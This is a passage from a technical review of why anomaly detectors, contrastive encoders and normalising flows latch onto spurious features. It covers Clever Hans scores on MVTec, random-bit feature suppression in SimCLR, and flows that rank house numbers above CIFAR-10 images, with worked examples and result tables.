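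In the extreme case, the score misses the anomaly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. If all normal points lie on a diagonal, like (1, 1) and (2, 2), the autoencoder learns to copy any point on that diagonal, including (1000, 1000). Bouman and Heskes also trained a convolutional autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, and found an image that resembled none of them but had a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error on the training digits was 8.47. In the bottle photograph, the autoencoder reconstructed only the defect well, and errors elsewhere kept the score high.

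Bouman and Heskes also compared activation functions on the same kind of artificial data. The region of low error extended well beyond the data with ReLU units but stopped near it with sigmoid units, which level off at both ends. Even with sigmoid units, a band of low error appeared between two separate clusters. This is evidence that architecture matters, but the failures on digits also depended on the random seed and could disappear and return during training. The training objective also contributes, because it doesn't penalise good reconstructions of abnormal inputs. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) argues that an autoencoder for this purpose should learn the distribution of the training data rather than simply minimise reconstruction error.

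### One-class models and lost features

A deep one-class model scores an image x by o(x) = ‖φ(x)‖², where φ(x) is a feature vector that should be close to zero for normal images. A defect can change the score only if it changes φ(x). Pooling merges neighbouring values, and a ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, so some changes to the image never reach the features. This helps a classifier, which should treat slightly different pictures of a cat alike, but a defect may be one of the changes the network removes. On an MVTec zipper, the score came mostly from the border between the fabric and the white background, although the defect was an opening in the zipper.

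The evidence that structure causes the wrong reasons is weaker here than for the KDE. Kauffmann and colleagues took φ from supervised classifiers, using one for handwritten letters and, for MVTec, the standard image network VGG-16. They also tuned a rescaling of the features on a validation set that included some outliers. The missing features may therefore reflect the labels and images used to train those classifiers, as well as the pooling and activations.

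In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) measured how much worse a detector performs without some of these features. They used features from another image classifier and scored MVTec images by their Mahalanobis distance from the mean of normal images, which gives more weight to directions that vary little among normal images. These scores separated defective from normal images with an AUC of 96.7%. Dropping the lowest-variance directions reduced the AUC to 93.4% when those directions held 1% of the variance, and to 87.1% when they held 5%. An encoder that keeps only high-variance directions, like the minimum-norm encoders of Xue and colleagues, would lose this information.

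Classification depends little on the low-variance directions of a network's features. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), a classifier that used the 9 highest-variance components reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 20.5% for one that used the other 503. Yet the low-variance components helped to distinguish abnormal inputs.

Rippel and colleagues also tried the plain distance from the mean, using the same images and feature network, and got an AUC of only 82.9%. The form of the distance therefore accounts for the gap of almost 14 points. This comparison shows a difference in detection accuracy, but it doesn't show which parts of the images either distance relied on.

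Training φ on normal images alone creates a further problem. The loss pulls every φ(x) towards a fixed centre, and the network can minimise it by sending every image to that centre, which makes all scores equal. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) lists the usual precautions, such as omitting the constant offsets in the network's units, a restriction on the architecture that helps to exclude this solution. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still names this collapse as the first deficiency of the standard method. Starting from pretrained features doesn't remove the risk. *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) found that simple ways of adapting them to normal images often caused a collapse.

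### A defect among 10,000 noisy pixels

Suppose again that an image has 10,000 pixels with independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.04, and that its score is the squared distance from the average normal image. A normal image scores about 400, with a standard deviation of 5.7. A factory sets its alarm threshold at 417, three standard deviations above the mean. A defect that shifts 100 pixels by 0.5 adds 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the score. The defective image therefore scores about 425, about 94% of which comes from noise, and triggers the alarm.

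Normal images contain as much noise on average as defective ones, so the defect accounts for the entire average difference of 25 points between their scores. A relevance map of the raw score divides up all 425 points, although an inspector mainly wants to know about the 25 that set this image apart. The map may therefore overstate how much the detector relies on the wrong features.

*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) also argues that other explanation methods, namely integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME, explain the shape of a model's function around an input regardless of how the input deviates from what the model predicts. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) instead explains an anomaly by comparing it with the nearest normal example. In the pixel example, this comparison would attribute about 25 points to the defect, and the positive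 and negative contributions of the other pixels would roughly cancel.

If the factory buys a better camera that reduces the noise variance to 0.03, normal images will score about 300 and the defective image about 325, so the old threshold will miss the defect. With a worse camera and a variance of 0.05, normal images would score about 500 and all trigger the alarm.

The better camera doesn't harm the ranking. The AUC for this defect rises slightly from about 99.9%, and a new threshold of 313 would catch nearly every such defect. The objection about shared background is therefore correct for the ranking. But the alarm depended on the amount of noise staying the same, so that part of the criticism still holds.

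More training images would not solve the problem, because they would make the average image more precise but leave about 400 points of noise in each score. Even a perfect density model would have this problem, because the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density is the squared distance from the mean, up to a constant factor and an added constant. In this example, the problem comes from using low density as the measure of abnormality, not from the KDE's errors in estimating the density.

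A different structure does help. Suppose the detector first averages the pixels in each of 100 blocks of 100 pixels, and the defect fills one block. The noise variance of each block average is 0.0004, so a normal image scores about 0.04 and the defective one about 0.29. Noise now makes up 14% of the defective image's score. A threshold three standard deviations above the normal mean, at 0.057, also works with the better camera, where the defective image scores about 0.28. However, this detector would miss a fine pattern of light and dark pixels that averages to zero within each block.

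Noise can also ruin a threshold in practice. *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) scored images by the distance between their features, taken from the self-supervised encoder DINOv2, and the nearest normal features. On MVTec bottles, a threshold that flagged 5% of clean normal images flagged all of them after Muhamath added pixel noise. Unlike in the worked example, the ranking also got worse. When both normal and defective images received the noise, the AUC fell from 100% to about 73%.

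Muhamath then filtered out the broad, correlated part of the feature differences, which brought false alarms on the noisy bottles back to 5%. But the same filter reduced the average AUC from 98.9% to 91.3% on four other MVTec products without added noise. Defects can also produce correlated differences, so filtering out irrelevant variation may remove the evidence needed to detect them.

### The Clever Hans score

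Kauffmann and colleagues combine detection and explanation in a single number:

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy.

Detection accuracy is the AUC. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the relevance map, without its negative values, and a map of the true defect. Both are percentages. A high Clever Hans score means that the detector separates defective from normal images well, but its relevance map doesn't match the defect. The table shows the MVTec class with the highest Clever Hans score for each detector, along with the explanation accuracy calculated from that score and the detection accuracy.

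| Detector and class | Detection accuracy | Clever Hans score | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE, wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| One-class model, toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |

The Clever Hans score is based on the assumption that a pixel's share of the raw outlier score measures how much the detector relies on it. This can be misleading. In the pixel example, the relevance map consists of squared differences from the average image, and its cosine similarity with the true defect is about 0.37. The Clever Hans score is therefore about 62.5, almost the same as for the KDE on wood, even though defective images rank higher only because of the defect. Subtracting the expected noise from every pixel raises the similarity only to about 0.42, because the noise still varies from pixel to pixel.

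Cosine similarity also depends on the size of the defect. A uniform map scores 0.1 against a defect that covers 1% of the pixels, but 0.5 against one that covers a quarter of them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) acknowledges that the map itself depends on how the researcher rewrites the detector as a network.

A detector can have a high Clever Hans score without detecting anomalies well. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 50, so its score could be as high as 50. On MNIST-C, one of the KDE's three highest scores was 31.0, for the spatter corruption, where its detection accuracy was 44.5, worse than guessing. A Clever Hans effect requires right answers, so the score is meaningful only alongside the detection accuracy.

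### Is the wood's grain a wrong reason?

The *Unifying Review*, which shares several authors with the 2020 paper, examines the KDE's result on wood more closely. The KDE had the highest AUC of nine detectors on this class, but its relevance map for a plank with a liquid stain highlighted the vertical grain instead of the stain. The review changed the KDE's kernel to effectively blur each image horizontally, which weakened the grain but left the defects intact. The average cosine similarity between the maps and the true defects rose from 0.34 to 0.38, while the AUC fell from 94.7% to 87%.

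This fall in AUC is a better test of the wrong reason than the map is. If the grain had only added the same background to normal and defective images, weakening it should have left the ranking unchanged or improved it, as the better camera did in the worked example. Instead the ranking got worse, which suggests the grain had helped separate the two groups. But the blur may also have weakened some small defects, so a firmer test would compare the grain of normal and defective planks directly.

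The experiment changed the kernel but kept the images and the density method, so it comes close to isolating the effect of the detector's structure. But *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* attributes the high AUC to a spurious correlation in the test set between the KDE's response to the stripes and the presence of defects. The 2020 paper attributes less of the problem to the data. The two accounts explain different parts of the result, since the pixelwise distance makes the score sensitive to the stripes, and the correlation in the test images makes that sensitivity produce right answers.

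Another test in the review suggests that a detector's structure affects which parts of an image it relies on. The KDE, the autoencoder and the one-class model all detected stripes added to handwritten digits with an AUC of 100%, but the one-class model's relevance map emphasised vertical edges, while those of the KDE and the autoencoder included parts of the digit itself. The digits alone can't explain these differences, but architecture may not be the only cause, because the detectors also had different objectives and the one-class model used features learned from other data.

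In other cases the wrong feature comes more directly from the data. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a one-class model trained with horse photographs as anomalies and ImageNet photographs as normal examples. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a watermark in the lower left corner, and the model gave the watermark high anomaly scores.

### Averaging the three detectors

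Kauffmann and colleagues proposed a simple repair based on the different weaknesses of their detectors. They rescaled each detector's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training images, then averaged the three:

o_bag(x) = ⅓ (o_KDE(x) + o_Auto(x) + o_Deep(x)).

They describe the average as a soft version of "or" because an image can get a high average if any one detector gives it a high enough anomaly score.

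On MVTec, the one-class model alone detected anomalies more accurately than the average of the three. Its mean AUC across the 15 classes was 87.9%, compared with 63.6% for the KDE and 63.1% for the autoencoder, so the average gave two-thirds of its weight to much weaker detectors. But the one-class model had stronger Clever Hans effects, and the group ranked the averaged detector first when it considered both measures. Some of the averaged detector's advantage on the Clever Hans score may come from its lower detection accuracy, which reduces the score even if the explanations don't improve. The group reports that the averaged detector's relevance maps overlapped the true defects more often than those of the single detectors, though they were relatively far from correct.

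Averaging the detectors' scores also doesn't keep a threshold reliable when the camera changes. Suppose the other two detectors each score the defect from the pixel example at 5 standard deviations above normal with either camera. With the old camera, the pixelwise distance is 4.4 above, and the average is 4.8. With the better camera, the pixelwise distance falls to 13.3 standard deviations below the old normal mean. This lowers the average to −1.1, so the combined detector misses a defect that the other two detectors clearly detect.

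## Controlled experiments with competing features

With the planks of wood, researchers had to work out afterwards whether the grain helped to predict defects. Experimenters can avoid that uncertainty by putting two known features into every image. They train an encoder on the images without labels, freeze it, and train a separate linear classifier to read each feature from the encoder's outputs. If the encoder learns a feature well on its own but poorly alongside another, the two features compete. Each classifier's accuracy, often called linear readout, measures whether a feature is present in a usable form, not whether a later model relies on it.

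### Random bits and digits of unequal size

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built three data sets with competing features. In one, they added channels to each image alongside red, green and blue. Each added channel held one random bit, repeated at every pixel. The usual crops and colour changes left these bits unchanged, so both altered copies of an image carried the same bits.

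On handwritten digits, readout accuracy dropped quickly after the first few bits. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Using other contrastive losses, changing the batch size and storing earlier negatives did not prevent this. BYOL, which has no negatives, had the same problem in preliminary tests.

The more bits an encoder reads, the less it can lower its loss by also learning what the picture shows. Suppose an encoder has to pick out the second copy of a picture from among 1,023 negatives, and it reads only the bits. With 2 bits, about 256 negatives have the same bits as the picture. With 10 bits, only one does on average, and with 15 bits, usually none do. An encoder that guesses at random has an InfoNCE loss of log 1,024 ≈ 6.93. Reading the bits lowers the loss to about 5.55 with 2 bits, 0.57 with 10 and 0.02 with 15, if the temperature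 is low enough that negatives with different bits contribute almost nothing. Once an encoder reads 15 bits, learning what the picture shows can lower its loss by at most 0.02.

Chen and colleagues call this saturation. They found that the batch size has to grow exponentially with the number of bits, so 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

Saturation explains why the encoder stops after learning the bits, but not why it learns them before the picture. The bits may be easier for the network to extract, which would be an inductive bias, and Chen and colleagues deliberately encoded them in an easy form. But the objective also favours the bits, because they are identical in both copies while the picture changes. An experimenter could separate these causes by hiding the same bits in a pattern that is hard for a convolutional network to extract. Augmentation would still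 leave the bits intact, so if the encoder then learned more about the picture, it would be because the bits were harder to extract.

The extra bits did much less damage to a variational autoencoder of the same size, because its loss includes the error in reconstructing the picture. It can't reach a low loss by encoding the bits alone.

Each image in another data set had two handwritten digits on a blank canvas of 112 × 112 pixels. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the group enlarged the other in steps. They trained ResNet-18 on random crops, either with labels or with SimCLR. The table gives a linear classifier's accuracy on the small digit, which appeared alone on the canvas for this test.

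| Width of the other digit in training | With labels | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 40 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 74.5% | 19.8% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network reached about 17%. At a temperature of 0.2, the encoder had therefore learned almost nothing about the small digit once the large one was 70 pixels wide, though it still recognised the large digit about 99% of the time.

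The supervised results show that the network can represent both digits. The number of objects isn't the problem either, because SimCLR's accuracy on a single digit stayed above 98% when the group trained it on up to 16 equal-sized, non-overlapping digits. Cropping may contribute, because a random crop misses a small digit more often than a large one. But crops missed the small digit just as often when both digits were small, and the encoder still learned it well. Most of the drop must therefore come from competition with the larger digit.

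For the third data set, Chen and colleagues placed nine copies of a handwritten digit over each ImageNet photograph and varied how many different handwritten digits appeared in the training set. Increasing this number had a similar effect to adding bits, because fewer photographs then shared a digit. The encoder became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising what the photographs showed. The number of different digits made little difference to a network trained with the photographs' labels.

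### Colour, shape and texture

Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on artificial pictures that each combined one of 10 colours, one of 10 shapes and one of 10 textures. They left out SimCLR's colour changes, which would have corrupted the colour feature. They trained another 7 encoders on handwritten digits placed over photographs from STL10, a collection with ten kinds of object. The encoders differed in the temperature τ or in how closely the negatives resembled the example.

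Among these encoders, colour and digits could generally be read out more accurately when the contrastive loss was lower, but shape, texture and the photographed objects less accurately. A developer who chose the encoder with the lowest loss could therefore get one of the worst at recognising objects.

This correlation doesn't establish that lowering the loss makes shape harder to read out. Robinson and colleagues computed all the losses at τ = 0.5 to make them comparable. Encoders trained at that temperature with ordinary negatives had an advantage, because their training had minimised that same loss. A higher temperature also favours colour, so temperature could explain both the low loss and the poor readout of shape.

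The temperature, τ, controls how much the most similar negatives count. If one negative has a similarity of 0.9 to the example and another has 0.5, the first influences the encoder e^(0.4/τ) times as strongly. This ratio is about 2.2 at τ = 0.5 and about 3,000 at τ = 0.05. Robinson and colleagues' second method, hard negative sampling, also gives similar negatives more influence, by choosing them more often.

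Suppose an encoder sorts pictures only by colour. The negatives most similar to a red square are other red pictures, which the encoder can't distinguish from it. At a low temperature these negatives dominate training, so the encoder has to learn shape or texture. But colour then does little to lower the loss. The group's theorem about negatives that share a feature implies that if every negative were red, the best encoder would discard colour.

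In the experiments, encoders trained with a high temperature or easy negatives represented colour well but shape and texture badly. With a low temperature or hard negatives, they represented shape and texture better and colour worse. On the photographs with digits, an encoder trained with the easiest settings was less useful for recognising the objects than the random network it started from.

One feature can gain much more accuracy than the other loses. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with a digit 60 pixels wide, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised accuracy on the small digit by about 64 points and lowered it on the large digit by about 1.

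Temperature and the choice of negatives are part of the objective, so these experiments show that the objective affects which features the same kind of network learns. They explain less about why the network favours colour when the task is easy. Robinson and colleagues suggest an analogy with simplicity bias and note that colour can be read out well even from an untrained encoder. They also found that texture always did better than shape, consistent with the known bias of convolutional networks towards texture. But they used only ResNet-18 in these tests, so they could not check whether another architecture would reverse that order.

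### Making the task harder for every feature

To improve one feature without losing another, Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification, or IFM. Let v be the vector for one copy of an image, v⁺ the vector for the other copy and vᵢ⁻ the vectors for the negatives. IFM changes these vectors in the way that raises the loss most, within a distance ε. The gradient of the loss with respect to v⁺ points along −v, and the gradient with respect to each negative points along v. The worst changes are therefore v⁺ − εv and vᵢ⁻ + εv. Since v has length 1, they lower the similarity of the two copies by ε and raise the similarity of every negative by ε. The loss becomes

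ℓ_ε = −log ( exp((v·v⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((v·v⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σᵢ exp((v·vᵢ⁻ + ε)/τ) ) ).

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The method takes two lines of code and adds no computing time.

Robinson and colleagues explain that the change weakens whatever features the encoder currently uses to tell images apart, so it has to find others. Dividing the formula through by its first exponential shows that the change is equivalent to counting every negative e^(2ε/τ) times, or about 1.5 times when ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.5. Pairs that the encoder already matches easily then keep more influence on training, so a second feature can lower the loss more.

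On the artificial pictures, IFM with ε = 0.1 improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at each of three temperatures. On the photographs with digits, it improved the readout of the objects only slightly, without worsening that of the digits. Since IFM changes only the loss, the gains on the artificial pictures show that the same network can represent more than it does when trained with the ordinary loss.

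The gains on ordinary photographs were small. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1% on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and from 69.0% to 70.3% on CIFAR-100. Either suppression was barely reducing these encoders' accuracy, or IFM removed little of the suppression. On lung scans from a study of 9,180 people, the R² for a measure of how much air a person can breathe out in one second rose from 0.566 to 0.615, though not every gain on these scans was statistically significant. The group adds that IFM isn't suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts, such as the camera traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

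### Wider networks and added labels

If an encoder drops features because it has too few outputs, as in one of Xue and colleagues' theorems, widening it should help. They tested this by adding two random bits to CIFAR-10 and one to CIFAR-100, then training ResNet-18 encoders of different widths w, each with 8w outputs. They also tested an encoder with w = 4 in which they widened only the last block of layers by a factor of 16, giving it as many outputs as an encoder with w = 64.

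The fine categories in the table are the 10 categories of CIFAR-10 and the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. The broad categories are vehicles and animals for CIFAR-10, and groups such as fish or flowers for CIFAR-100.

| Encoder | Outputs | CIFAR-10, fine | CIFAR-10, broad | CIFAR-100, fine | CIFAR-100, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 4 | 32 | 34.38% | 86.73% | 11.67% | 23.53% |
| w = 4, last block widened | 512 | 58.12% | 94.09% | – | – |
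| w = 64 | 512 | 71.96% | 96.82% | 34.11% | 52.32% |
| w = 128 | 1,024 | 76.69% | 97.65% | 38.51% | 57.40% |

Widening only the last block produced about 63% of the gain from w = 64 on the fine categories of CIFAR-10. The number of outputs therefore seems to matter, although the wider block also gives the network more capacity. The remaining gain must come from widening the earlier layers, since the number of outputs is the same.

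These comparisons kept the data, loss and optimiser the same, so the gains come from the architecture. It is less clear that they come from reduced competition with the bits, because a wider network usually learns better features on any images, and the table has no results for images without bits. With a single bit, about half the negatives also have the same bit value as a given image, so the encoder still has a strong incentive to use the image content to tell them apart.

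In other experiments, the group trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-100 with a loss that also used labels. Accuracy on fine categories was 41.37% without a bit and 35.72% with one. That difference of less than 6 points is much smaller than the 27 points gained by widening the network from w = 4 to w = 128. The bit may harm a narrow encoder trained without labels more than this, but much of the gain from width probably has nothing to do with the bit.

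Xue and colleagues have clearer evidence from digits, where they varied the number of bits and the number of outputs of a five-layer network. More bits worsened the suppression and more outputs reduced it, except at 15 bits, where more outputs didn't solve the problem. This fits the earlier calculation, because an encoder that captures 15 bits can hardly lower its loss any further, so training does little to make it use additional outputs for information about the digit.

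The loss with labels is a weighted sum of the group's supervised and unsupervised contrastive losses:

L_joint = β L_supervised + (1 − β) L_unsupervised.

On digits with random bits, the accuracy of the readout rose from 61.21% with the unsupervised loss to 79.37% with the joint loss at β = 0.5. On CIFAR-100 with one bit, at β = 0.8, the joint loss also did better than either part alone:

| Loss | Fine categories | Broad categories |
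|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 28.13% | 61.10% |
| Unsupervised | 34.11% | 52.32% |
| Joint | 35.72% | 63.94% |

The supervised part used only the broad categories, which explains why it did so well on them and so badly on the fine ones. The joint loss succeeds because an encoder can't minimise the supervised part without information about the class. This confirms that the objective matters, but the joint loss doesn't help with an encoder meant for tasks that nobody has chosen yet, because a user needs to know the task and have labels for it before training starts.

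### Dividing the image into parts

A user may have no labels but still know which parts of an image matter. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (Farndale, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) presents SpliCER, a method that uses this knowledge. SpliCER divides each image into components, such as channels or regions, and encodes each one separately. The main encoder receives the whole image, but training divides the projector's output vector into chunks and matches each chunk to one component. Part of the vector is therefore reserved for the features of a faint component. After training, users need only the main encoder and the whole image.

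Farndale and colleagues tested SpliCER with images that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a 1 to a photograph of a truck. Shah and colleagues had used similar images in their supervised experiments. To measure what the encoder had learned from the photographs, Farndale and colleagues trained and tested a linear classifier on images with randomised digits. Compared with 50% for guessing, accuracy was 64% for an encoder trained with VICReg, 68.4% for SpliCER with the photograph as a component, and 72.6% for a network trained on the photographs alone.

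They also tried matching the whole output vector to the photograph. Accuracy for the photographs was 68.3%, almost the same as with SpliCER, but accuracy for the digits fell from 99% to 70%. SpliCER improved accuracy for the photographs while keeping accuracy for the digits at 98.5%.

The same test also produced a full Clever Hans effect, because both features indicate the class, unlike Chen and colleagues' random bits. Even with SpliCER, the linear classifier trained on unaltered images was about 99% accurate on other unaltered images, but its accuracy dropped to 51% when the digits were randomized. The representation contained information about the photographs, but the classifier had relied on the digits. Farndale and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

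SpliCER made a larger difference on 19-channel microscope images of bowel cancer tissue, in which most channels record one protein each. Some channels vary about a thousand times less than the strongest one, but a biologist may need them to distinguish similar immune cells. When the task was to distinguish three kinds of T cell, SpliCER raised accuracy from 57% to 81% with VICReg and from 55% to 85% with SimCLR. On the easier task of distinguishing broad cell types, accuracy stayed close to 90%.

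The group then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, and found that the large gain required both dividing the vector and using separate components. With VICReg, matching the whole vector to every component gave 52% on the T cells, and dividing the vector without separate components gave 61%.

A simpler idea is to rescale every channel to the same variance, since the theories in earlier sections predict that encoders learn high-variance features first. Rescaling lowered the standard encoder's accuracy on T cells from 57% to 36%. The group suspects that a few very bright pixels dominate each channel, so rescaling squeezes the other values into a narrow range. When they clipped the extreme values first, the standard encoder reached 56%, no better than without rescaling. These results don't refute the theories, because the variance of a whole channel can differ from the variance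 of the feature that a biologist needs.

For chest X-rays, Farndale and colleagues used an existing program to outline the lungs, then treated the lungs and the rest of the image as separate components. Accuracy at detecting pneumonia rose from 84% to 87% with VICReg and from 85% to 91% with SimCLR. These figures don't show whether the encoder relied less on lettering or other marks outside the lungs.

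Farndale and colleagues describe SpliCER as an architecture, but its main encoder is an ordinary ResNet. SpliCER instead changes the targets that the encoder's output has to match, which are part of the objective as defined here. It also depends on the user dividing the image sensibly, and it may harm features that extend across several components.

### Planted features and natural ones

Chen and colleagues concede that many of their data sets are not fully realistic, and explain that competing features are very hard to control in large collections of natural images. Their random bits are more likely to cause suppression than most natural artefacts are, because augmentation never alters the bits and 15 of them are enough to identify almost every image in a batch.

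The lettering on an X-ray may or may not have these properties. A mark naming one of eight equally common hospitals carries three bits, so about 128 of 1,023 negatives would share it, and the encoder would still need other features to tell those scans apart. A printed patient number is unique to each patient, so if crops left it readable, an encoder could match copies by the number alone, much as it did with 15 random bits. But small printed digits are harder for a network to read than a channel of constant value, so the encoder might learn something about the lungs first.

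Colour is a natural example of the same competition. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues point out that SimCLR learns much worse representations if its augmentations don't change the colours. The microscope images are another natural example, since nobody deliberately introduced the difference in strength between the proteins.

The size of the effect in current large encoders is harder to judge from these experiments, which used smaller networks. Xue and colleagues used ResNet-18 and a five-layer network, and Farndale and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 from scratch in 2025. A larger encoder has more outputs, which should reduce competition between features. But a larger encoder wouldn't necessarily help when one feature identifies nearly every image, because the loss would still saturate.

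The experiments also don't show how the choice of optimiser affects suppression. Robinson and colleagues trained their encoders on the artificial pictures with Adam, Xue and colleagues used SGD with momentum on CIFAR, and Chen and colleagues used LARS, which adapts the step size for each layer. Suppression occurred with all three, but the data and networks differed too much to compare its strength. An experimenter could test the optimiser's effect directly on the two-digit canvas by training the same network on the same crops with two optimisers, stopping both runs at the same loss, and comparing how well each encoder represents the small digit.

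## Density and diffusion models when the architecture changes

A density model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles can give photographs of house numbers a higher density than its own training images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found this with several kinds of model in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Later experiments changed the structure of such models but kept the data and the objective the same, so their results are direct evidence on the narrow claim about architecture.

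### House numbers above photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a density model, on CIFAR-10. They measured density in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464, while images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset averaged 2.389. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a density ratio of roughly 2^3,300 in favour of the house numbers.

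A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to new pictures of clothing. The digits averaged 1.833 bits per dimension and the clothing 2.958, where a lower figure means higher likelihood. A model trained on celebrity faces from the CelebA collection also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to new faces. The same problem appeared in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models with different starting weights hardly changed the result.

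The order doesn't reverse when the two datasets swap roles. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured how well low density identifies images from another dataset, using Glow and a related model called RealNVP:

| Training images | Images to detect | AUC, RealNVP | AUC, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 6.0% | 5.5% |
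| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 99.99% | 99.96% |

A model that simply gave smoother images a higher density would, when trained on house numbers and tested on photographs, match the AUC of above 98% that these models reach. It would also fail, as they do, when trained on photographs and tested on house numbers. A developer who ran only the first test might conclude that the model had learned what house numbers look like, but if the model relied on smoothness, the high AUC would be a Clever Hans effect.

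### How a flow computes a density

Glow and RealNVP are normalising flows. A flow maps an image x to a vector z = g(x) of the same size through an invertible function g. The designer chooses a simple density for z, usually a standard Gaussian, and the density of x follows from the change-of-variables formula,

log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|.

The last term, the volume term, measures how much g stretches the space around x. In one dimension, if g doubles all distances, the volume term doubles the density. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts g to raise the average of log p(x) over the training images.

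Both models build g from coupling layers. Each layer uses a mask to split the image into pixels x_a that it keeps and pixels x_b that it changes:

z_a = x_a,  z_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a)).

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the kept pixels alone, so the layer is easy to invert. The layer's volume term is the sum of the values in s.

A large s raises the volume term, but it also magnifies x_b + t(x_a), which lowers the Gaussian term unless −t(x_a) is close to x_b. The density is therefore high when a layer can predict the changed pixels accurately from the kept ones. If the prediction error has a standard deviation of ε, the best scale is 1/ε, and each predicted pixel contributes log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant. If the network raises s to match, halving the error adds one bit per predicted pixel, which is about the size of the gap between photographs and house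 numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues found that in Glow, the volume term was higher for the house numbers, while the Gaussian term was slightly higher for the photographs. They then removed the scaling from the coupling layers, which made the volume term the same for every image. The house numbers still had the higher density, so the problem doesn't require a varying volume term.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

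RealNVP normally uses a checkerboard mask, so each pixel that a layer changes is next to pixels that the layer leaves unchanged. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whatever the picture shows. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on clothing and gave it a handwritten digit, its layers predicted the digit's changed pixels well. The scale, the factor by which a layer multiplies the changed pixels, was especially large in patches of a single colour.

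To stop the layers from relying on neighbouring pixels, the group tried a horizontal mask, which makes each layer predict one half of the image from the other. In a flow with three layers, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected. The second and third layers, however, reproduced their halves almost perfectly, even for digits, although a network trained only on clothing can't infer the top of a digit from its bottom. The group attributes this to co-adaptation, in which the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half and the second layer decodes it.

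The group argues that a flow's inductive biases influence how it ranks unfamiliar images more than maximum likelihood does. Their Proposition 1 supports this by showing that, for any bounded density p, any finite set of other images and any number c, some density p′ equals p on every training image and is at least c on all the others. The proof constructs p′ by keeping p unchanged in tiny balls around the training images, which together contain at most half the probability, and moving the remaining probability to a small region around the other images.

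This p′ would be easy to catch because it gives almost every new photograph a density of zero, but a less extreme version would not be caught this way. Suppose a model moves 1% of its probability from photographs to smooth pictures such as house numbers. The log-density of each photograph falls by log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.015 bits, or about 0.000005 bits per dimension, which no developer would notice. If smooth pictures occupy a far smaller region of image space than photographs, 1% of the probability would still give them a much higher density. Their log-density would be less than 7 bits lower than if they had all of the probability, which is small compared with a gap of 3,300 bits.

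### Changing the masks and the capacity

Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP models of the same size with different masks. With their cycle mask, the flow predicts each quadrant of the image from the previous one. This is meant to make information about a quadrant pass through several layers before the flow can use it to predict that same quadrant. In another experiment, they put a bottleneck layer with only l values in the networks that compute s and t. They trained all of these models by maximum likelihood.

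| Structure | Trained on clothing, tested on digits | Trained on faces, tested on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | Digits higher | House numbers higher |
| Horizontal mask | Digits higher on average, but by less | House numbers higher on average, but by less |
| Cycle mask | Clothing higher on average | House numbers slightly higher |
| Narrow bottleneck | Clothing much higher | House numbers slightly higher |

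As the group reduced l on the clothing data, the flows assigned lower density to the digits but the same density to the clothing. The flows therefore fitted the clothing equally well but ranked the digits differently, which is close to the matched comparison needed for the narrow claim. They also differed internally. With l = 10, the layers could no longer predict the changed pixels of a digit accurately, and some of their outputs for digits resembled clothing.

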